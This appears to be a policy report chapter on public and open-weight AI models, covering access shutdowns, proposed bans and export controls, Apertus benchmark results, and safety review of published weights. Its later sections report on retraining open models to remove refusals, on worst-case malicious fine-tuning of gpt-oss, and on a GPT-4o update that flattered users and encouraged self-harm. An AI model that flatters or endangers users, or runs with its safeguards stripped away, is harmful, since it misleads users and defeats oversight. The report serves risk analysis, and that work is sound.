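The June 2026 order shows how quickly users can lose access to a hosted model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and removed both models the same day, including one that was a commercial product for hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the order was the first time the United States had applied export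 controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

Rivals saw a sales opportunity. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model any business could download and run, regardless of borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that both releases were responses to the order. The order can have influenced only their timing and marketing, because large models take longer than a day or two to train, but the pitch was a good one. In August a group of American senators made a similar point, warning in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), that the administration's unpredictable approach gave people more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

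A state-run service could be more stable than this or less so. Its founding law might guarantee users a notice period before any shutdown and a right of appeal, which Anthropic's customers did not have. But a government that wanted the service closed for a week could order its own agency to close it, and no company would publish a protest that evening. A new majority in parliament could also end the service at the next budget.

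### The American debate over banning open weights

Published weights are hard to withdraw, but the US government spent much of 2026 considering whether to try. It was worried about Chinese models, partly because of what people might do with them and partly because American businesses had come to depend on them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had looked at four measures the year before:

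- putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts companies off from American business unless they get a licence;
- issuing a security advisory to scare companies away;
- making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and pay for any breach;
- using powers over domestic supply chains against the models.

Colleagues who wanted less regulation stopped all four. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 revived the idea. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter against what they called "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Commercial interest explains some of this split, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic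 sell access to models that compete with the free ones. But TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it.

Cabinet members later debated sanctions, the blacklist and a rule against American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They then backed off, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October no developer had been blacklisted for copying American models. In November, *Reuters* reported that the administration was weighing a much milder rule, which would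 make companies say on their websites that they use a Chinese model (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which activity the government wants to stop.

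A ban could do little to stop people from keeping copies of a model they already have. The trade magazine Open Source For You reports that US officials accept they can't realistically remove or block models that companies have already downloaded and run on their own servers. It would also be hard to define what counts as a copy. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe.

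*Downloading a new copy* is easier to forbid in theory, but Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech before it is published, which lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think constitutional protection of speech probably does not cover weights themselves, but they still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, so a court could rule either way.

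A government's real power is over hosting and buying. Large cloud companies are few, well known and afraid of fines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has passed concerns the government's own purchases. One law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

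A ban enforced through hosts would therefore affect the people who rely on them. A bank with its own GPUs could quietly keep using Kimi K3, at some legal risk, while a small firm that paid a cloud company for access would lose it at once. Open weights protect users from losing a model only if they can run it themselves or find a host outside the government's reach. Few can do either with the largest models, as advocates of a public service rightly point out.

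Open weights may not protect even a national government from foreign pressure. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, and Sharma recounts that Malaysia retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept using the weights, but it had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

### Controls and promises about the next release

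Someone who has a copy of a current model still depends on a developer for future ones. Sharma considers this dependence the real source of Chinese influence, because countries that adopt Chinese models come to rely on "the next release they don't have". Of two proposals from October 2026, one could restrict future releases and the other would encourage them.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not to access through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies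 in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports entirely, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

Under the draft rules, a company abroad could keep the Qwen or Kimi model it already has. A future open-weight release might need a licence if it contained restricted technology, and officials can refuse or delay even a simplified licence. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But by July Chinese authorities had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, so further restrictions may follow. The American order of June cut foreigners off from a hosted service but didn't restrict downloads. Because the Chinese draft would put conditions on transferring the model itself, though not on using hosted services,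 a foreign user who wanted protection from both governments would need to have already downloaded a copy.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American open-weight releases to be more predictable. It says they are voluntary one-offs, so software developers can't plan around the next one and choose Chinese models instead. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs. The Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection, known as a safe harbour, should have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

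This bargain would give users a commitment to a successor model, which neither a licence nor a download can give them. The value of that commitment would depend on how capable the released versions had to be, since a laboratory would want to release models too weak to compete with its paid service. A laboratory could also give up the antitrust protection if the releases started to cost it more than the protection was worth. Users would still have to run the released models themselves or find someone to run them.

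### A clinic with patient records and a poor connection

Suppose a rural clinic has two nurses, a visiting doctor, a good laptop and a 2-megabit-per-second internet connection that fails for hours at a time. The staff want a model to summarise patient records, translate what patients say and draft referral letters. Their country has no AI service, but a richer country runs a public one.

The foreign service may not admit them, because they are not residents. If it does, perhaps as a form of aid, they get a stronger model than any laptop can run, pay little, and need no technical skill. But the service stops working whenever their connection drops. Every record they send crosses a border and may end up in another government's logs, which their own country's privacy law may forbid. A security order like the one of June 2026 could also end their access in an afternoon. If their own government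 set up a service instead, they would qualify as residents and the records would stay in the country, but they would still depend on the same bad connection.

With open weights, the first obstacle is the download. At 2 megabits a second, the 2.2-gigabyte K2-Horizon model takes about two and a half hours to download. A 27-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte per weight to fit on a good laptop, takes about 15 hours. Kimi K3 would take 72 days, and the clinic couldn't run it anyway. The visiting doctor could also bring either of the smaller two on a memory stick. Once installed, the model works during outages and the records never leave the building.

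Running its own model also has disadvantages for the clinic. A small model will make more mistakes on difficult cases, and there is no guarantee that it can handle the local language or local diseases. Someone has to install it, test it on past cases before anyone relies on it, and check that the licence allows medical use. Records kept on site can still be stolen, for example on an unencrypted laptop. Mozilla notes that closed services usually come with built-in compliance with HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. A clinic that runs its own model has to handle compliance itself.

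The local model is the better main system for this clinic because the staff need privacy and a tool that works without a connection. When the connection is up, they could still use a hosted service for a second opinion, with names and other identifying details removed. The World Economic Forum article similarly recommends that hospitals use small local models for sensitive data and larger systems for harder tasks. A city clinic with a fast connection, no technical staff and a trustworthy national provider might reasonably rely mainly on a hosted service instead.

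## How capable and how widely used publicly built models are

Public institutions in several countries have trained foundation models and published the weights, so people can download these instead of a company's models, though the public models are usually weaker. Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented, with detailed test results and a year of use outside the laboratory. It performs much worse than company-built models on most tasks and better on a few.

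### Apertus and its data rules

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, lead the project with CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors to the first version from ten institutions, including a law firm.

Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, it trained the existing models further. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion more for the large one. The new version accepts images and sound as well as text, takes in four times as much text at once, and can optionally reason before answering.

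About 40% of the training text for version 1.0 was not in English. Xu and colleagues put the number of languages at more than 1,000, while Swissinfo's September 2026 review, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, puts it at more than 1,800. Neither number is much evidence of how well the model works in those languages, and Xu and colleagues did not evaluate the rarest ones.

The data rules are stricter than full openness requires. The team trained only on openly available data, excluding anything behind a paywall or under a restrictive licence. If a website added a file in 2025 telling automated crawlers to stay away, the team also removed copies of its pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. It deleted personal information too, and used a training method that skips some tokens so that the model is less likely to memorise whole passages. On the download page, swiss-ai's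 *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the team promises new weights at least twice a year to reflect deletion requests. It advises users to replace their copies every six months, but new deletion requests have no effect on copies that users don't replace.

### Test results

Xu and colleagues gave the large Apertus model and competing models the same tests, with any reasoning mode switched off. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

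| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B (non-profit) | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Gemma 4 31B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
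| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a great deal in ten months, especially at mathematics and following instructions. But Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, beat Apertus 1.5 on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. The score of 32% on the science questions is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Gemma, which is less than half the size of Apertus, scored higher even on knowledge of Switzerland.

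The small Apertus model compares better. It scored higher than any other model in its size class, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, on three tests of following instructions. But Qwen was far better at mathematics, scoring 87% on MATH-500 to Apertus's 51%.

Switching on Apertus's reasoning mode helps both model sizes, but not enough to catch up. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a math competition for strong American school students, the large model solved 22% and the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 solved 79%. Apertus is also unreliable on facts. When Xu and colleagues asked the large model short factual questions, it answered about 60% of them incorrectly, slightly more than version 1.0 did.

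The builders' choices helped with translation. On Swiss government documents translated from German to Italian, the small Apertus model scored 82.2 on an automatic metric, and Gemma 4, nearly four times as large, scored 82.8. Apertus had no close competitor in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Bilingual raters, who did not know which model had written what, gave its translations from German into one Romansh variety 77 out of 100, compared with 3.5 for EuroLLM 22B, another publicly funded model, and zero for Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral. The raters were the researchers themselves and people from their professional networks, but the automatic scores also put Apertus far ahead of Gemma in Romansh.

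The model got worse at some other languages between versions. Automatic scores for translation from English into Swahili, Tamil and Urdu fell by five or six points. For Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet, the score on a measure that counts matching strings of characters dropped from 55 to 8, probably because the model answered in the wrong alphabet. A team with limited staff can't give a thousand languages the attention it can give Romansh.

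### Downloads and actual use

Apertus was downloaded more than four million times from Hugging Face in its first year, according to Swissinfo. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative versions. Nobody has to report using a published model, so there are probably more deployments than he knows of, though some of the 70 may be small trials.

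For comparison, Tan and colleagues looked up monthly Hugging Face downloads in late January 2026:

- 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B;
- 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI;
- 170,000 for Olmo 3 7B.

Four million downloads in a year is about 330,000 a month, which would put Apertus between Pythia and Olmo, although the Apertus total probably covers several models. Tan and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the most widely used open models come from rich companies. But governments built none of the three models, so the comparison is mainly between a company and non-profits. The exceptions they note are closer to public AI. LAION, a non-profit that trained its models on public supercomputers, had 14 million monthly downloads for CLAP, which links sounds to text, and between one and two million for each of several image models.

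These figures count file downloads, which are a poor guide to how many people use a model. A nightly test script can add 30 downloads a month without adding a user, while a hosting company can download the weights once and serve a million customers. Small models that developers build into other software, like CLAP, are downloaded by people who may never have heard of them. Age also affects the comparison, since in January 2026 Llama 3.1 had been out for a year and a half and Olmo 3 for about two months.

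The canton of Ticino, where the main language is Italian, is using Apertus to translate administrative documents. In July, CSCS (2026) described the translation service as already in operation, but Swissinfo wrote two months later that the canton had decided to migrate to Apertus, so the changeover may still have been under way. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages and doesn't want to send them to a commercial provider. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company whose clients include the canton, told Swissinfo that the company often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages, and that it isn't doing this as charity.

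Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one of several starting points for medical models.

The Zurich digital agency Liip tested Apertus for longer than most and decided against using it for clients. Liip's chatbot, ZüriCityGPT, answers questions using the city's website. The main version runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and from September 2025 Liip ran a parallel version on Apertus. *Apertus after 8 months* (Liip, 2026) draws on 39,000 conversations with the main version and 3,400 with the Apertus version. On matched questions, Apertus gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 81%, but Liip rated only 55% of Apertus's answers as good, compared with 72% of GPT-4o-mini's. Apertus also scored 0.50 on faithfulness,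 a measure of how well the source documents support the chatbot's answers, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79.

Liip calls these practical measurements rather than a scientific study, and the two systems did not always face the same questions or the same version of the website. But Liip is a partner in a series of Apertus programming events and has no obvious reason to be harsh. Its head of generative AI projects, Josef Kruckenberg, told Swissinfo, "We felt it wasn't ready yet." He found version 1.5 more useful and better at admitting when it lacked information, but still behind on faithfulness, and thought it was too early to plan client work with it. The search software also contributed to errors. For example, the chatbot gave an old figure for Zurich's population partly because the search software had supplied an outdated page.

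### Prelude and other public models

The European Union's largest project of this kind is OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. It released its first official model in December 2026, nearly two years after the project began. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data, and about 35 other languages make up the remaining 20%, a much smaller proportion than in Apertus. Many European languages have too little text online, so the consortium has helped to create synthetic text to fill the gap.

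The OpenEuroLLM consortium says that Prelude ranks "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on multilingual tests and is broadly competitive in English with fully open models of its size. These are the consortium's own assessments, and it published the scores on separate dashboards. Prelude has had no post-training, and therefore no safety training, so it cannot yet be used as a conversational assistant. The consortium promised a post-trained version within weeks and lists a 32-billion-parameter model as next.

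Spain's ALIA-40b is larger. Its developers trained it from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and code, according to *ALIA 40b*, AlphaNeural's copy of the model's documentation. Sweden's GPT-SW3 had a narrower purpose. Tan and colleagues describe it as a response to the poor performance of models such as ChatGPT in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages.

Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts other developers' models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, and the team can switch to a better starting model when one is published. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the team chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

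### Two gaps, of four months and two years

Open-weight models as a group are only slightly behind closed ones. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model was five points below the best closed model on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The average gap on that index has been eight points, or about four months of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, open-weight models held the four places directly below the leading closed models.

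The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line tasks, against 88.8 for the closed model Sol. On professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Closed models also did much better at finding scattered facts in very long texts. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

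Companies built the models that are four months behind, while Apertus is much further back. Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimated for Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. This is one user's judgement, but Magnolfi's company makes money from Apertus, so it has little reason to exaggerate the model's weaknesses.

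Xu and colleagues' tests suggest a similar delay, even against open-weight models. The small Apertus 1.5 model is a little better than Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released almost exactly two years earlier, in 2024. It beat that model on 14 of 19 tests and lost on five. The large Apertus model had not yet caught up with the Llama of December 2024, which was not the best American model of its time, so two years may understate how far behind the large model is. The scores also can't establish whether the gap is closing, as Swissinfo suggests, because the best models improved over the same ten months.

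If open-weight release costs about four months and Apertus is about two years behind, most of the delay must have causes other than openness.

### Why publicly built models lag

Training a stronger model takes more computing time than most public projects can get. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, the large Apertus model took about 7 × 10^24 operations across both versions, below the Sanders bill's threshold of 10^25. Prelude took about a thirteenth as many.

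European governments have also divided their computing time among separate projects. Tan and colleagues list models for French, Finnish, Italian, Norwegian and Swedish, most of them trained with grants of time on public supercomputers. Each project produced a usable model for its language, but none had enough computing time to come close to frontier models. OpenEuroLLM is an attempt to pool the effort, with more than 10 million GPU-hours on four large machines. But its coordinator, Jan Hajič, said in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that securing enough computing for the final models remained a significant challenge.

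Apertus had one of Europe's largest machines, so spreading computing resources too thinly doesn't explain its weaker results. Xu and colleagues put the time allocated to version 1.5 at 9 million GPU-hours, on top of what version 1.0 had used. That alone is slightly more than the whole Olmo 3 family took on chips of the same generation, excluding the time spent producing data. The comparison is rough, but the Olmo team got considerably better results in mathematics and programming from a similar amount of computing time.

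Post-training probably explains part of the difference. The Olmo developers put a great deal of effort into teaching their models to reason. The Apertus team left tool use out of its reinforcement learning, the practice stage of post-training. The team says it did not design the post-training for agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Binaghi confirms that Apertus is behind other open-weight models in this area.

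Sharing a public machine can disrupt a project in ways that GPU-hours don't measure, whereas a company with its own data centre can plan its use around one project. Midway through the Apertus project, another user needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and the team could train only at night and at weekends. When the team collected images from the web, requests to blocked sites led internet providers to blacklist an address that CSCS shares among its users, so the team had to stop and build a filter.

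**Lawful data** is the explanation the builders' partners mention most. Teo says that fully open developers have to do without some data, and that this affects performance. Binaghi agrees but describes only a slight loss of quality. Other evidence supports the milder claim. Olmo and K2 Think V2 are also fully open, and both are far better than Apertus at mathematics. Their developers may have followed looser data rules than the Swiss, so strict rules could still explain part of the gap. But OpenEuroLLM and its partners have built MixtureVitae, a training collection of permissively licensed text, and report that it matches or beats strong collections with looser rules.

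K2 Think V2 is fully open, and it has state backing because it comes from the Abu Dhabi university that later built K2-Horizon. It solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, while Apertus solved 22%. A public institution can evidently do much better than Apertus if it has enough money and makes reasoning a priority.

Staffing is harder to measure. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that public bodies cannot attract talent. The Apertus papers suggest that keeping staff is at least as hard as attracting them. Of the 17 people on the core team for version 1.0, six were on the core team for version 1.5 and two more are listed as contributors. Such turnover is normal at universities because students graduate. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), counts training specialists among the project's main purposes, since few students anywhere get to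 work on a modern model. But people who learn to train a model in Lausanne can leave for companies, and the next version then depends partly on newcomers.

Some of the gap in capability comes from deliberate choices. Work on Romansh and on tracing every dataset doesn't raise a model's score on tests of graduate-level science. A company would probably have spent that effort on programming, because customers pay for it.

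### Whether governments can keep pace

Critics such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute say that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. The record largely supports them on speed. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, about two years after version 1.0, in a field that Magnolfi says advances every three months. OpenEuroLLM took nearly two years to produce its first official model, which still can't chat.

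Tan and colleagues answer that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that governments can build difficult things, but not that they can keep up with fast-moving competitors, since Hubble had no private rival releasing a better space telescope every few months.

Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the Apertus project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and is meant as something trustworthy for organisations to build on. Lavrovsky likewise says that it wasn't designed to rival ChatGPT. This is a fair answer to users who called version 1.0 unusable because it was a poor chatbot. But Apertus doesn't support Ezra Klein's suggestion of a frontier-level model under public control, because its developers weren't trying to build one. The Abu Dhabi models are better evidence that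 a government could, though even they don't show a public builder matching the leading closed models.

### When a weaker model still broadens access

If Apertus did not exist, many of its users would download Gemma or Qwen, which are free and stronger at most tasks. A public model therefore broadens access only for people who can do something with it that they couldn't do with the best company-built model available to them.

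Romansh speakers have the clearest reason to use Apertus. Their language has only tens of thousands of speakers, too few to interest most companies, and Apertus translates into it much better than any rival that Xu and colleagues tested. Researchers who need to trace a model's behaviour to its training data also have a reason to use it, although Olmo serves them too. Some organisations may also have to show that a model's developer respected copyright and opt-out requests.

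Ticino's wish to keep migrants' papers on its own machines is not a decisive reason to choose Apertus over Gemma, because the canton could run either model there and get about the same quality when translating German to Italian. Apertus does add documented training data and a development team in the same country.

A weaker model can also be enough for an easy task. Liip's chatbot gave acceptable answers about as often with Apertus as with GPT-4o-mini, because most of the information was already on the city's website and the model only had to relay it. Liip advises organisations to decide on the use before choosing a model, and considers Apertus good enough where independence matters and the source documents are in order. Apertus would not satisfy a city that wants every answer to be good and faithful to its sources.

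A free model two years behind can hardly replace a current one as an agent for writing software or working through a long research task. Someone who wants such an agent gets more from Kimi K3, through either an inexpensive commercial host or a public host that runs the same weights.

Public models would become more important if companies stopped publishing theirs, as Meta may already have done with Llama. Switzerland would then have a working model, a tested recipe and some people who know how to use it, but it would start about two years behind and with less help from companies' models than it has now. The Apertus team used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to critique answers in the final stage of training its small model, and Prelude closely follows the published design of Qwen 3.

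## Safety review before release and correction afterwards

In a safety review, testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a model, and whoever ordered the review can delay or refuse the release. The result matters little for a model as far behind the frontier as Apertus, because anyone who means harm can download something stronger. It would matter far more for a frontier-level model of the kind Klein wants the public to own. If the review of such a model misses something, a provider that hosts it can still correct the mistake, but a developer that has published the weights mostly can't.

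### What a host can correct

A host controls every computer that runs its model, so it can open the service to a few hundred testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone, and stop at any point. Once people are using the model, the host can search the logs for misuse, close accounts, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, and retrain or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien et al., *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

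In August of the same year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger version. If it had had the same fault as GPT-4o, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it couldn't have deleted the old one from users' computers. A company that hosts a model can reverse most of the many small decisions it makes about it, but a company that publishes the weights can't reverse the release.

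Publishing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. Screening programs run alongside a model, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The weights do retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but people can train it away. Retraining on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework adds that one capable team can remove the safeguards and share the result with people who have no technical skill.

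Misuse of altered models is already common. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Hosting a model does not guarantee its safety. Users trick hosted models too, and a host has to notice misuse before it can act and can't take back answers it has already given. A state-run provider has the same tools as a company for correcting a model after release, but only if nobody has published the model's weights. If it hosts Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and finds a problem, it can close its own service, but people can still get the same model elsewhere.

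### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This test is more useful than refusing every tool that could help a criminal, which would rule out search engines. The reviewer first names a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails, and establishes how serious it is without the open model and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope with it. The reviewer then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse and asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk, because many online videos already do the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the research on the dangers of open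 models had skipped this comparison.

The reasoning still holds, but the test has become harder to apply. Open models in 2024 could do much less than those of 2026, so comparing them with a search engine was often enough. A reviewer in 2026 mostly compares a new open-weight model with other open-weight models, which allows total risk to rise gradually. If every developer may beat the best existing open model by three points on a test of dangerous knowledge, ten successive releases can raise the top score by thirty points without any reviewer objecting. OpenAI's researchers warned of this in 2025 and said developers should also assess absolute risk. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to check periodically whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

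Reviewers have also begun to assess what an attacker could turn a model into, in addition to how the published version behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international scientific meeting, says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious retraining.

Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need a lower limit on risky abilities, because an ability that would be tolerable behind a host's safeguards may be intolerable in a model anyone can download. This recommendation runs somewhat against Z.ai's own interest, since the company made its name with open-weight models. The framework considers a model's abilities, who might misuse it and where it might run, and weighs these against society's capacity to cope. The same model could therefore pass in a well-defended country and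 fail in a badly defended one. That works for a hosted service with users in one country, but published weights reach every country at once. A reviewer would have to judge them by the capacity of the least prepared country, which is much harder to estimate.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The most thorough published worst-case review is the one OpenAI carried out before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but not build one from scratch. They privately retrained the larger gpt-oss model until it almost never refused, and trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

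They then compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and none of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three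 quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Needing that many attempts would make it much harder to attack a live system unnoticed.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed their work and agreed that the model did not reach the High capability level. The company then published the weights.

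The comparison with other open models probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, and retraining would probably have made them more dangerous. But they may not have found the most dangerous version of gpt-oss. They say that their training sets were small and their supporting tools simple, and an attacker in 2028 will have better ones. OpenAI can retest a hosted model whenever new tools appear and withdraw it if the results have changed, but it cannot withdraw published weights, so a review of them has to remain correct for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

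Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The American company Thinking Machines has since done something similar for its Inkling models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, reported internal tests, versions retrained not to refuse, and early access for four outside organisations, one of which looked for signs of scheming and sabotage. The company found no material added risk, but it also says that Inkling is not among the most capable models, which made the test fairly easy to pass.

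### Four to seven months for defenders

When a dangerous ability appears first in closed models, people get some time to prepare before it appears in a model anyone can download. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated this delay at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

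The estimate rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The testers also ran models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few such networks. These networks have no active defenders, so they are easier targets than a well-protected company. The testers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards barely slowed the testers down, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but never for long.

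The delay before open-weight models catch up helps only if defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. If open-weight models trailed it by four to seven months, they would reach a similar level between August and November. UK AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict this, because April had brought an unusually big jump. In July, Kimi K3 was still far from that level. UK AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the newest closed models.

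But in mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as close to the American models. If that is right, the delay was near the short end of the range.

Four months is enough for a browser company that can fix a flaw and send the update to a billion people overnight, but it doesn't help a hospital with a scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. It also gives less benefit to organisations outside the circle of early users, because they have to wait for others to find and fix the flaws. The estimate covers only hacking, and defences against a biological threat, such as new vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, usually take much longer than seven months to put in place.

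A state-run provider could use the delay before release better than a company, because it could give early access to every public hospital and water utility in the country. But this would require a frontier model, and no public builder has one.

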